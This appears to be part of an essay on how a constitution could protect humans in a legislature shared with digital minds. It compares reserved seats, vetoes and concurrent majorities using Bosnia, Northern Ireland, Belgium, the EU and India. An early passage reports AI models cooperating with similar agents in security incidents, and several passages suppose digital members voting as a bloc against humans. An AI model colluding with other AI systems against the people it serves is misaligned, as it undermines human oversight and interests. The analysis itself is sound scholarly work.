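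There is also reason to doubt broad claims that AIs think alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known paper's claim that language models converge on the same creative answers. They concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish this, and that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied. Even so, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors for time they collected from 15 models compared it to a river.

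Digital members could also disagree and still vote together, as human party members do, if they saw cooperation with similar minds as worthwhile. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, while one never cooperated at any level. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, which suggests that a bloc of seventy would be hard to organise. However, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) cites recent security incidents in which OpenAI's models showed a strong tendency to cooperate with similar agents,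 and expresses doubt that AI agents will draw a strict line between themselves and others.

None of this shows that digital citizens would vote as a bloc on everything, but humans lose whenever 51 digital members agree on a bill. Two digital parties with 40 and 30 seats could disagree about everything else and still vote together to cut payments to humans, so it would be prudent to design the guarantee as if they will.

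### What a seat gives besides a vote

A member whose vote has no power can still use its seat to influence decisions in ways that no voting index would predict. France began boycotting the Council's meetings in mid-1965, and the prime minister of Luxembourg, the smallest member, chaired the talks in 1966 to bring France back. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, the prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the governments talking and proposed the compromise that ended the crisis by giving each country an informal veto where its vital interests were at stake.

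Luxembourg could also gain power through a voting pact. Suppose the three Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) decided their position by majority vote among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Under the 1958 rule, Luxembourg would be pivotal with probability 3/16 instead of zero. Belgium and the Netherlands would each keep the 3/16 they had without the pact. Human members could make a similar pact with small digital parties, but would sometimes have to vote against their own wishes.

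The right to make proposals can also help. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* cites bargaining models in which a member whose vote is never pivotal still has some power, because the others may accept its proposal to avoid delay. These results assume that no member belongs to every winning combination. A digital party of 52 would belong to all of them, and it could ignore human proposals indefinitely.

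Seats on committees would let human members read bills early, warn human voters about them and question ministers. Human members might also find a mistake in a bill that the digital majority would be glad to correct. But all these advantages work by persuading or helping other members, so they are worth least when a majority has a clear goal that conflicts with human interests.

### Do the indices leave out what matters?

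Critics usually object that power indices ignore what voters want. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argue that the indices either ignore policy preferences or include them in ways that give unstable results, and that they can't capture procedure, especially the power to set the agenda. For instance, a digital speaker who chose which bills came to a vote could withhold every bill on which humans would be pivotal.

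Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices are meant to measure only the power that comes from the voting rule. They call this *a priori* power, and think it useful as a benchmark even where voters' preferences are known. People writing a constitution seldom know who will want what in thirty years, and even if they did, it would be unfair to tailor the rule to today's alliances. Random voting is then the most neutral assumption. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis dispute this too, and criticise modelling uncertainty as if all outcomes were equally likely.

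Some later work treats the two positions as less opposed. *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (Leech, 2003) argues that analysing voting power is a much more general method than calculating the standard indices. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) shows that those indices follow from a broader measure under a particular assumption about other voters' preferences. In a yes-or-no vote, a pivotal voter can choose between two outcomes and any other voter has only one, so the average number of outcomes open to a voter depends on what one assumes about how the others will vote.

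How often humans decide a vote depends heavily on the assumption that parties vote as if by coin toss. Against digital parties with 40 and 30 seats, humans are pivotal exactly when the two parties disagree. If the parties vote alike with probability a, humans are pivotal with probability 1 − a, which is one half under the coin-toss assumption. But if the parties agree on 95 per cent of the bills that would take something from humans, humans decide only 5 per cent of those bills, however often they decide bills on other subjects, such as road-building.

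The guarantee exists for the occasions when most digital members want something at humans' expense, so neutrality makes less sense here than in a council of states whose alliances shift every few years. The blocking rule is a better guide because it doesn't depend on what the digital members want. If a law needs 67 of 100 votes, 34 human members who stay united can stop it however the other 66 vote.

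## How do vetoes and concurrent majorities compare with seats?

Humans holding thirty reserved seats can't outvote seventy digital members who vote together, but a veto could let them block a bill even if humans made up only 1% of the electorate.

### One bill under three rules

Suppose the state pays every human 100 coins a month. A new bill would cut the payment to 60 and spend the savings on power stations for data centres.

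A human chamber with an absolute veto can block this bill even if the open house passes it by 99 votes to 1. The digital majority must then drop it or make an offer, such as a cut to 80 coins in return for free medical care.

If the veto covers only subjects listed in the constitution, the human chamber can stop this bill too, since payments to humans would surely be on the list. But the majority could leave the payment at 100 coins and tax food heavily enough to take 40 coins a month from a typical human. Digital minds don't eat, so they would pay nothing. Unless the list also includes taxes, the chamber can't stop the food tax bill, which costs humans as much as the first bill.

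A concurrent majority rule can work in a single chamber. All the members vote together, and a clerk counts the votes twice, once for the whole assembly and once for the human members alone. A bill must win both counts to pass. Suppose humans hold ten of the hundred seats and all oppose a bill that every other member supports. The bill wins the first count by 90 to 10 but fails because it loses the second by 10 to 0. Five of the ten human members would be enough to block it, because a tie is not a majority, whereas blocking it under a 67-vote rule would take 34 members.

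The rule can also apply to both groups, so that a law needs a majority of the digital members as well. Humans would then lose some of their power to pass laws. In a legislature with 30 human members and digital parties of 40 and 30, the humans could no longer pass a bill with the support of the smaller party alone, because the bill would also need 36 of the 70 digital votes.

None of the three rules helps humans raise the payment to 120 coins if the digital members are united against it.

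### The case for a minority veto

The American politician John C. Calhoun made the classic argument for concurrent majorities in *A Disquisition on Government*, published posthumously in 1851. He argued that taxes and spending divide any country into people who pay more than they receive and people who receive more. A majority has an incentive to join the second group and make the first pay more, and elections don't prevent this because the majority wins them. Calhoun's remedy was to give each major interest either a share in making the laws or a veto over them.

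John C. Calhoun expected mutual vetoes to produce compromise rather than paralysis, because every interest would suffer if government stopped. He compared the interests to a jury, whose members listen to one another because they must all agree on a verdict. The comparison works less well if one side can wait longer. In a budget dispute, humans who need to eat might have to give in before digital minds that could pause themselves for a year.

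Calhoun wanted to protect the slaveholding South, and his scheme would have given enslaved people no veto. A veto protects its holders' interests, even an interest in keeping power over others. If humans owned the computers on which digital citizens ran, they could veto a law giving those citizens a right to keep running.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a more general argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Suppose a group must choose n, the number of its members who have to agree before it acts. Each member expects some loss from decisions made against their wishes. This loss, E(n), falls as n rises and reaches zero when everyone must agree. Each member also bears part of the burden of reaching agreement, D(n), which rises with n, and rises steeply near unanimity because the last few people can hold out for large concessions. The best n minimizes E(n) + D(n). It need not be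 a bare majority, and it can differ between subjects.

On this reasoning, humans should want a veto over laws that could impoverish them but not over road-building, which favours limiting the veto to a list of protected subjects. The argument is less likely to persuade the digital members. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people choose a voting rule without knowing which side of later votes they will be on. Digital minds who expect a permanent majority have little to fear from a low threshold, so a human veto would only disadvantage them.

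### Vetoes protect whatever is already law

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that all veto players will accept or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

Suppose the payment to humans is now 100 coins. The digital majority would ideally pay 40 and the human chamber 120, and each side prefers whichever amount is closer to its ideal. The digital majority will accept only a cut and the human chamber only an increase, so the payment stays at 100. This benefits humans, who would get 40 if their chamber had no veto.

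Now suppose that data centres bid up the price of land and electricity until 100 coins buy what 25 used to. No law was passed, so humans had nothing to veto, and they need a new law to recover what they have lost. The digital majority's ideal is the equivalent of 40 old coins, so it will reject anything above 55, which is further from that ideal than the current 25. If the open house makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, humans will get 40.

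The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this kind of change "drift," in which a law stays the same while the world changes until the law no longer serves its purpose. Humans would be especially exposed to drift. The fall in wages that Shulman and Bostrom fear, for example, would not require a legislative vote. New technology could also give digital minds control of things that no law yet covers.

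Anthony McGann's *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) argues against vetoes in general. A rule that makes laws hard to change protects minorities who like existing law, but it also makes it harder for minorities harmed by existing law to change it. McGann argues that simple majority rule gives the worst-off minority its best chance of improving its position, because majorities are unstable. Suppose two digital parties with 40 and 30 seats agree to split 100 coins equally and leave humans with nothing. Humans, with 30 seats, can offer the smaller party 60 coins and keep 40. The larger party can then make a counter-offer to either of them, and the bargaining can continue. No group can be sure of staying in the winning coalition, so each has a reason not to treat the losers too badly.

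The protection McGann describes depends on coalitions that can break up, so it fails if the seventy digital members stay together. But his warning about existing law still applies. A human veto would be most useful in its early years, when humans had written most of the laws, and would lose value as changing conditions made those laws worse for them.

A constitution could reduce the problem by changing what happens when no bill passes. It could tie the payment to prices, for example, or make the licences of large data centres expire every five years unless the human chamber renewed them. The majority would then regularly need the human chamber's approval, and humans could bargain for new laws in return. But deadlock would do more damage, because it could shut down the computers on which digital citizens ran.

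### Bosnia: ten votes out of forty-two

Bosnia and Herzegovina has some of the strongest group vetoes in any working legislature. The 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended a war between Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, included a constitution that divides the country into two "entities": the Federation, where most Bosniaks and Croats live, and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. The exact rules are in the *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, on the website of OHR, the international office that oversees the agreement.

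In Bosnia and Herzegovina, every law must pass both the 42-member House of Representatives and the 15-member House of Peoples, which has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Three of a people's five delegates can declare that a bill would destroy a vital interest of that people. The bill then needs a majority of the voting delegates from each of the three peoples. If most of another people's delegates object to the declaration, a commission of three has five days to settle the matter. If it fails, the matter goes to the Constitutional Court.

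Parties rarely use this veto. *Of veto players and entity-voting* (2011) reports four uses in eleven years. Bosniak delegates tried it in May 2008 against a non-binding resolution on a Croat public broadcaster, and the court found that no vital interest was at stake.

They prefer a second rule, entity voting, which applies in both houses. A majority is supposed to include at least a third of the members from each entity. If it doesn't, the chair and the two deputy chairs have three days to reach an agreement. If they don't, the house votes again, and the bill fails if two thirds or more of either entity's members vote against it. Republika Srpska has 14 of the 42 members in the House of Representatives and five of the 15 in the House of Peoples, so its members can block a bill with ten votes in the first house or four in the second. The Federation has twice as many seats in each house, so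 its members need 19 votes in the first or seven in the second.

Members who use entity voting don't have to give a reason, and no court reviews its use. *The Dayton Concept of Performing Legislative and Other Functions*, a severe critique by Begić, a law professor at Tuzla, cites a count of 156 reform laws blocked this way between 1997 and 2007, 136 of them by members from Republika Srpska. Another 55 acts were blocked between December 2018 and mid-2021. According to Begić, Serb delegates have never used the vital-interest veto in the state parliament.

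The laws blocked in 2021 included two that Bosnia needed to buy Covid-19 vaccines quickly. The House of Representatives passed both unanimously, with thirty votes. In the House of Peoples, nine delegates voted in favour, four from Republika Srpska voted against and one abstained. The second vote in April had the same result, and the four votes against were enough to block both laws.

Begić says that the 55 blocked acts had nothing to do with the rights of any people or the position of either entity. Many politicians in Republika Srpska would dispute that, because they want a weak central state and can see a threat in almost any law that expands its role. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Constitutional Situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2005), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, reported that some parties there thought the existing arrangements perfectly adequate.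 As McGann would predict, the group most content with existing law used the power to block changes most.

Counts of blocked laws probably understate the effect of these rules. The Venice Commission thought the main problem with vetoes was that politicians don't put a proposal to a vote if they expect a veto. It also criticised the House of Peoples for having a purely negative role. The House of Representatives does the legislative work and makes the compromises, while delegates to the House of Peoples defend their own people and have no stake in whether a law succeeds. A human-only chamber could easily develop the same habits. The Commission recommended abolishing the House of Peoples and moving its veto to the House of Representatives. The equivalent for humans would be to replace a separate chamber with a concurrent majority.

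### Northern Ireland: thirty signatures

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but thirty members can sign a "petition of concern" to require a cross-community vote. The proposal then needs either a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists, or 60 per cent of all members voting, including at least 40 per cent of each group. The votes of members registered as "other" count only towards the total.

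Until 2022 one party could supply all thirty signatures for a petition of concern, and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had 38 seats. The political scientist Jonathan Tonge told MPs that members tabled 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016, 86 of them from unionist parties (Hansard, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2021). Unionists used the veto on social and moral issues such as same-sex marriage, but Tonge said they used it most often on welfare reform.

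Unionists and nationalists in the Northern Ireland Assembly both used the petition of concern on the same welfare bill. According to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*, the DUP opposed 47 amendments and submitted most of the petitions on the bill. The nationalist parties Sinn Féin and the SDLP then used a petition to block the bill itself at its final stage. The parties settled the dispute in a wider political agreement, and the British Parliament passed the legislation.

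In January 2020 the parties promised to use petitions only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort. The Northern Ireland secretary told Parliament that none was presented in the next two years (Lewis 2022, *Petition of Concern Mechanism*). The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* then tightened the rules. Thirty members must present a petition, and thirty must confirm it after a 14-day consideration period. They can't all belong to the same party, and they can't use a petition to stop the Assembly punishing a minister or member for misconduct.

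The restraint lasted until January 2026, when the DUP and two smaller unionist parties petitioned against a motion asking for Northern Ireland to have observer status in the European Parliament. The motion fell, and agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* (2026) describes this as the first successful petition since November 2015. The 2020 agreement had ruled out petitions against motions without legal force, such as this one. But four years after the Act, the Assembly still hadn't adopted the standing orders needed to apply the reforms, according to SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026). The cross-community Alliance Party called the petition an abuse in *Reform of petition of concern essential after latest abuse says Tennyson*. The DUP's leader replied that the motion was an attempt to draw Northern Ireland away from the United Kingdom, and remaining in the United Kingdom is a vital interest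 for unionists.

If a legislature had thirty human members, a signature rule copied from Northern Ireland would require all of them to sign. If one was ill or disagreed, the others would need a digital member's signature to start the procedure.

### Belgium: a pause and a double majority

Belgium has a milder device for ordinary bills. Members of each house of its federal parliament belong to a Dutch or a French language group, and Dutch speakers are the majority. Under Article 54 of the constitution, three quarters of a language group can sign a motion saying that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities. This "alarm bell" suspends the bill and sends it to the cabinet, which has thirty days to give an opinion and may suggest amendments. The house can then vote as usual. A group can use this procedure only once on each bill and cannot use it on budgets.

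Szabó (2022), in *Ethnic conciliation in parliaments*, counts two uses of the procedure since it began in 1970. In the second, French speakers protested against new electoral boundaries around Brussels. The procedure didn't settle the dispute, which led to a government crisis and early elections before the parties resolved it in a wider reform of the state.

The alarm bell works partly because it sends the bill to the cabinet, where the two sides negotiate and the minority has half the seats. Belgium's constitution requires equal numbers of French- and Dutch-speaking ministers, leaving aside the prime minister. If humans used a similar procedure in a country with an all-digital cabinet, they would get a thirty-day delay and then a refusal.

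Belgium uses a concurrent majority for the rules of its federation. A special-majority law needs a majority in both the Dutch and the French language groups of each house, with most members of each group present. It also needs two thirds of all votes cast. The constitution lists the subjects that need such a law. As Szabó notes, Belgium built much of its present federal structure this way, so a concurrent majority doesn't always prevent change.

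Szabó concludes from a comparison with the western Balkans that hard vetoes sharpen conflicts and that informal arrangements based on trust work better. But the comparison can't show whether hard vetoes worsen conflict or conflict leads groups to demand hard vetoes. Bosnia adopted strong vetoes because its peoples had just fought a war, while Belgium's communities worked out their arrangements over decades and already governed much of their own affairs. A soft veto is easier to accept when the other side is unlikely to do serious harm. If humans needed protection from a hostile digital majority, their position would be closer to Bosnia's.

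### Who decides what counts as vital?

A veto over everything avoids the need to define a vital interest, but it can cause the kind of deadlock that Bosnia has suffered. If the veto covers only vital interests, somebody must decide what counts as one. Gargarella, in *Derechos de veto para minorías vulnerables* ("Veto rights for vulnerable minorities"), compares two ways of doing this. A constitution can list the protected subjects, as North Macedonia's does with language, education, culture and local government, but lists are inflexible and the majority may have written them. The minority can instead decide for itself which interests are vital, but this leaves the term vague and open to abuse.

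A list that protected humans from a digital majority would be especially hard to write. A list from the 1990s would probably have included language and schools, but this one would need to include the air, food, water and temperatures that human bodies require. The majority could still find something the drafters had missed. A broader clause, such as "any law that burdens humans more than digital minds", would cover the food tax, but it would also cover nearly every other law.

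A group that can decide for itself which subjects are vital tends to call every subject vital. Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, point out that a veto rewards parties for presenting mundane issues as vital ones. The subjects of petitions in Northern Ireland included flags, abortion, the Irish language and planning reform. The political scientist Arend Lijphart, who developed the theory of power sharing, expected leaders to use vetoes sparingly for fear of retaliation. Gargarella doubts this, since blocking a law is often the surest way to protect a group's interests and is what its voters want. Lijphart's argument would be weaker still if only humans had a veto, because digital members would have to retaliate in some other way, perhaps by trying to abolish it.

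Courts can judge whether a veto claim is reasonable, but this shifts power to the judges. Bosnia's constitution requires its court to review a vital-interest claim for "procedural regularity", and the parliament's summary, *Protection of the vital national Interest*, describes the task similarly. The court has nevertheless examined the substance of claims. In a 2004 case about higher education, it upheld one argument for a veto and rejected another. If digital members appointed most of the judges in a shared state, they could narrow the human veto one case at a time.

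### What breaks a deadlock?

Outsiders could break deadlocks in both Bosnia and Northern Ireland. From December 1997, the High Representative, the international official who supervises Bosnia's peace agreement, imposed laws and dismissed officials who obstructed the agreement. The Venice Commission judged that Bosnia's system had more or less functioned only because of this role. In Northern Ireland, the British Parliament could legislate when the Assembly could not. A state shared by humans and digital minds might have no such outsider, and a foreign government might not be neutral, since it would probably be run by humans, digital minds or both.

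Levy and O'Flynn propose a permanent constitutional umpire, such as a court, a commission or a panel of citizens. It would test vetoes much as courts test limits on rights. For the payment bill, it might ask whether the human chamber was protecting a genuine interest, whether a narrower objection would have protected it as well, and whether the benefit to humans justified the loss to everyone else. The last question is dangerous for a small minority. If 900 million digital minds each gain a little from the cut, an umpire who adds up gains and losses may rule against 100 million humans who each lose a lot. Levy and O'Flynn also concede that merely creating an umpire gives little reason to expect the parties to accept its decisions.

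Other common remedies weaken the veto or abolish it in practice. A referendum would leave the decision to an electorate that was nine-tenths digital. A time limit would reduce the veto to a power to delay bills, like that of the British House of Lords. Leaving the deadlock unresolved can destroy the constitution. In Cyprus, disputes over separate Greek and Turkish majorities contributed to the breakdown of power sharing in 1963.

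A group can also cause a standstill without using its formal veto. The House of Peoples can't meet unless three delegates from each people are present, so any three Serb delegates can stop it by staying away. In February 2022 the DUP brought down Northern Ireland's executive in protest at post-Brexit trading rules, and the Assembly stopped functioning until early 2024. Human members might threaten something similar, but only if the constitution required their presence, because otherwise the digital members could carry on without them.

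### Getting round the human members

A majority could try to win over the people who hold a veto instead of fighting it. Under a concurrent majority, it would need the votes of only six of ten human members to pass a bill, or 16 of 30. Six people are easier to bribe, threaten or persuade than 16, so a concurrent majority is safer when combined with reserved seats that keep up the number of human members.

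A majority could also get around a group's veto by changing who belongs to the group. In November 2001, about 70 per cent of members of Northern Ireland's Assembly voted for the candidates for first minister and deputy first minister. The vote still failed because the candidates fell just short of a majority among unionists. Three members of the Alliance Party then re-registered as unionists, and the second vote succeeded. Many people were relieved, because the power-sharing government might otherwise have ended. But the same manoeuvre could defeat any concurrent-majority rule if members can choose their own label. Szabó reports that the Venice Commission has advised that double majorities work only if members can't change groups for a particular vote. The security of a human veto would therefore depend on the rule for deciding whether an upload could register as human.

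The table compares the safeguards when the digital members vote as a bloc, except where it mentions allies.

| Safeguard | Power to block | Power to pass | Risk of deadlock | Ease of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty reserved seats, with a 51-vote rule | None | Only with at least 21 digital allies | Low | Hardly worth attempting, because the bloc needs no human votes |
| Human chamber with an absolute veto | Any bill | None without a majority in the open house | High | Requires a majority of the chamber |
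| Human chamber with a veto on listed subjects | Only bills on the list | None without a majority in the open house | Moderate, with disputes over the list | Possible through the chamber or through whoever interprets the list |
| Concurrent majority in a shared assembly | Any bill | Needs an overall majority, and a digital majority too if the rule is mutual | High | Easy if there are few human members or members can change their label |

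## Is there precedent for giving a smaller group more seats per head?

Many democracies give small territories more seats per head than large ones. A Maltese citizen has about nine times as much representation in the European Parliament as a German, and a Wyoming resident has about 69 times as much in the US Senate as a Californian. Guarantees of extra representation for a kind of person, wherever they live, are rarer and usually much smaller.

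### Malta and Germany

Each country in the European Union elects its own members of the European Parliament. The EU treaty requires the division of seats to be "degressively proportional", so larger countries get more seats than smaller ones but fewer per head. Each country gets between six and 96 seats, and the total can't exceed 751. The European Council (2023) gave Germany 96 seats and Malta 6 for the term from 2024 to 2029. On Eurostat's population figures for January 2024, one German member represents about 870,000 people and one Maltese member about 94,000.

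The treaty sets limits but no formula, so governments have bargained over the seats. In January 2011, at the Parliament's request, seven mathematicians and a political scientist met in Cambridge to find a formula that would end the bargaining. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, describes what they agreed. A country with population p gets a fixed base of b seats, plus one more for every d inhabitants, up to a maximum of M:

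A(p) = min{b + p/d, M}

The group chose a base of 5 and a maximum of 96, and rounded fractions up so that even the smallest country would get six seats. They then adjusted d, the number of people per additional seat, until the seats added up to 751. With the populations of the time, d was 819,000. Malta, with 412,970 people, was due 5.5 seats, rounded up to 6. France, with 64.7 million, was due 84.02, rounded up to 85. Germany would have had 105 without the maximum.

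The Parliament shelved the formula, which would have cut Greece and Belgium from 22 seats each to 19, and Portugal, Hungary and the Czech Republic from 22 to 18. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) calls such losses a major political obstacle, and reports that the responsible committee accepted none of the four methods presented to it in January 2017. The European Council then asked the Parliament to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026. Humans would do better to settle their number of seats before digital minds get the vote, because nobody would yet have seats to lose.

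### A population that keeps growing

Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta, and that ratio changes slowly. Digital minds could outnumber humans by any ratio that hardware allows. Suppose each group's seats are proportional to its population raised to a power a. If a = 1, this is ordinary proportionality, and if a = 0, both groups get the same number of seats. With H humans and r digital minds for every human, the human share of seats is

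Hᵃ / (Hᵃ + (rH)ᵃ) = 1 / (1 + rᵃ).

If a = 1/2, seats are proportional to the square root of population, and humans get 9.1 per cent of the seats at r = 100 and about 1 per cent at r = 10,000. The table compares this rule with two that contain a fixed element, for a 100-seat assembly. In the "base" column, each group gets 15 seats and the other 70 are divided in proportion to population.

| Digital minds per human | Proportional | Square root | Base of 15 each | 30 reserved for humans |
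|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 15.7% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 15.0% | 30% |

If seats are allotted in proportion to each group's population raised to a fixed power, any power above zero eventually leaves humans with almost no seats as the digital population keeps growing. If the two groups start out equal and the digital population doubles every month, using the square root of population instead of population itself only doubles the time it takes for humans to fall to a given share of seats.

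A principled case for weighting groups by the square root of their size goes back to Penrose. When N people vote at random, each person's chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly proportional to 1/√N. If each group's members then vote as a bloc, weighting the blocs in proportion to √N can roughly equalise individual voters' influence across groups. But this assumes that people vote independently, and copies of the same mind might not. It also requires several blocs, because with only two the larger one decides everything.

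The Cambridge group considered power laws and rejected them as arbitrary and hard to explain to citizens. *A power-weighted variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (2011) uses a power law, but only to allocate the seats above a base of five, so the smallest countries keep their minimum.

A base protects humans only if the number of groups stays fixed. Grimmett reports that the Cambridge meeting discussed how to shrink the base as more countries joined, and one suggestion was to set it at 135/n for n countries. Doubling the number of countries would then halve each one's base. If every family of digital minds could count as a separate group, digital minds could shrink the human base by dividing into more families, even without making more copies. It would be safer for the constitution to give humans a fixed share of the whole assembly.

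### How unequal would thirty seats be?

In *The Value of a Vote* (2001), the political scientists David Samuels and Richard Snyder compared malapportionment in 78 countries. Their index takes each district's share of seats, s, and its share of population, v, adds up the differences and halves the total:

M = ½ Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ|

The result is the fraction of seats that would have to be reallocated to make representation proportional. If humans are 1 per cent of the population and hold 30 per cent of the seats, the index is ½(|0.30 − 0.01| + |0.70 − 0.99|) = 0.29. The other figures in the table are Samuels and Snyder's, except the one for a human-only chamber.

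| Chamber | Index |
|---|---|
| Human-only chamber, humans 1% of the population | 0.99 |
| Argentina's Senate | 0.49 |
| Brazil's Senate | 0.40 |
| US Senate | 0.36 |
| Switzerland's Council of States | 0.34 |
| Shared assembly, 30% of seats for humans | 0.29 |
| Germany's Bundesrat | 0.24 |

The American index has hardly changed. At the 2020 census, 17 states each had more than 2 per cent of the population. Together they had 70 per cent of it, but they elect only 34 of the 100 senators, which gives an index of 0.36. The 26 least populous states have less than 18 per cent of the population but elect a majority of the Senate.

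Thirty reserved seats look moderate by this measure, but the index does not show how unequal individual votes can become. With two groups, it equals the favoured group's share of seats minus its share of the population, so here it can never exceed 0.30. If humans fall from 1 per cent of the population to 0.01 per cent, the weight of a human vote rises from 42 times that of a digital mind's vote to almost 4,300 times, but the index rises only from 0.29 to 0.30.

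The comparison also makes reserved seats look better than they should, because every other chamber in the table is an upper house. Americans who are underrepresented in the Senate also vote for a House of Representatives with seats allotted by population. In a single shared assembly, digital citizens would have no second house to make up for the inequality.

### What extra seats buy

Over-represented places tend to receive more public money. The best evidence comes from the American states, where federal courts in the 1960s ordered legislatures to redraw districts with equal populations. *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (2002), by Stephen Ansolabehere, Alan Gerber and James Snyder, found that counties with more seats per head had been receiving more state money per head, and that the advantage disappeared after the redrawing. The paper estimates that equal districts moved about $7 billion a year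 from formerly over-represented counties to formerly under-represented ones. Because the courts imposed the change on many states at about the same time, the shift is hard to attribute to other differences between the counties.

Evidence from the US Senate is less clear. Small states receive more federal money per head, but they also differ from large states in other ways. In *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?* (2013), Valentino Larcinese, Leonzio Rizzo and Cecilia Testa argue that population growth explains much of the gap, because federal budgets adjust slowly when people move to fast-growing states.

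In *Senate Representation and Coalition Building in Distributive Politics* (2000), Frances Lee suggests why a small state's votes might attract money. A senator from Wyoming has the same vote as one from California, but a grant large enough to win the Wyoming senator's support costs far less. Anyone assembling a majority therefore has a reason to start with the small states.

Humans might become cheap partners in the same way. Paying 100 million humans another 20 coins a month costs two billion coins a month, however large the digital economy grows. As it grows, a digital party that needed thirty more votes might find that sum easier to afford. But a party that already had 51 votes wouldn't need to pay anything.

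### India's frozen shares

India has had a milder version of this dispute for fifty years. Its constitution allots seats in the lower house, the Lok Sabha, to states by population, adjusted after every census. In 1976 Parliament froze each state's share at its 1971 census level, and in 2001 it extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. According to Patel (2026), in *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*, the freeze was meant to keep states that promoted family planning from losing seats to states that did not.

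The population then grew faster in northern states than in southern ones. By the 2011 census, a member from Uttar Pradesh in the north represented 2.5 million people and a member from Tamil Nadu in the south about 1.85 million. Dividing the 543 seats by population would have raised Uttar Pradesh from 80 seats to 89 and cut Tamil Nadu from 39 to about 32.

In April 2026 the government proposed enlarging the house and ending the freeze on each state's share of seats. The bill got 298 votes to 230, short of the 352 needed for a constitutional amendment. Its replacement, the 132nd Amendment Bill, would give every state 50 per cent more seats and keep the shares frozen until 2051. The house could have up to 850 seats, although the law minister expects 816, according to Hindustan Times' *Delimitation work likely to need until at least ’29 poll cycle* (2026). Tamil Nadu would gain about 20 seats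 and Uttar Pradesh 40, with no change in either state's share.

The lower house passed this version by 363 votes to 166 on 1 December 2026 (Mohan, 2026, *Landmark delimitation Bills pass after pitched debates, reshaping India’s electoral map*). The upper house followed by 177 to 65 on 3 December, and two regional parties from Tamil Nadu, the DMK and the AIADMK, voted in favour. At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must still ratify the bill. In *Delimitation Bill gets Parliament nod*, Sultan (2026) expects ratification to go smoothly because the ruling alliance governs 20 states. By 5 December the upper house's secretariat had asked the states to ratify the bill (Nair, 2026, *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026*).

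India's five southern states have 129 of the 543 seats, or 24 per cent, too few to block an amendment without allies. Blocking one wouldn't have saved the freeze on seat allocation, which was due to lapse after the next census. The southern states got another 25 years of the freeze because the government wanted a larger house and needed votes to get one. If a guarantee of human seats expired after fifty years, humans would have to ask an assembly with seventy digital members to renew it, and they might have nothing to offer that the majority needed.

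India's reasoning partly applies to digital minds. Humans can't copy themselves, so they deserve no credit for not doing it. But a freeze also removes a reward for growth. With thirty seats reserved for humans, digital minds as a group would gain no seats by making more copies. Individual digital parties could still copy themselves to win some of the other seventy seats from one another, so the guarantee would not stop the growth.

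The disparity would also be much larger than India's. A vote in one Indian state is worth about 1.35 times a vote in another, and even this has produced decades of argument. With 900 million digital voters, a human vote would be worth 3.9 times a digital one, and the ratio would rise as the number of digital voters grew.

### Does losing every vote justify extra seats?

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives one of the main arguments for special protection in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). His argument concerns persistent minorities, groups that lose almost every vote because the same majority is always on the other side. He distinguishes this from tyranny, since a majority might sincerely try to treat the minority well, by its own idea of good treatment, and still overrule the minority's opinion every time. Members of the minority then have equal votes but can see that their judgement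 never counts, which undermines the public equality that Christiano thinks gives democracy its authority.

Humans could easily end up in this position. A well-meaning digital majority might replace food markets with free, nutritionally perfect rations and never understand why humans objected. But Christiano's argument supports a veto or self-government better than it supports thirty seats, because if the seventy digital members always vote together, thirty human members would lose as often as ten.

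Theories of group representation offer stronger support for reserved seats. Jane Mansbridge, in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), argues that members who share a group's experience are most useful when the group distrusts other politicians, or when its interests on a new issue are still unclear. Both conditions would probably hold between humans and digital minds. Will Kymlicka points out in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that a group needs only enough seats to be heard, which for a very small group may be more than its proportional share. One human in a hundred-seat assembly could not follow every committee, but ten or fifteen might.

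Some of this literature would not support guaranteed seats for humans, at least at first. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young reserves group representation for oppressed or disadvantaged groups. When digital minds first got the vote, humans would own most property and would have written every law. They would need guaranteed seats because of what might happen later.

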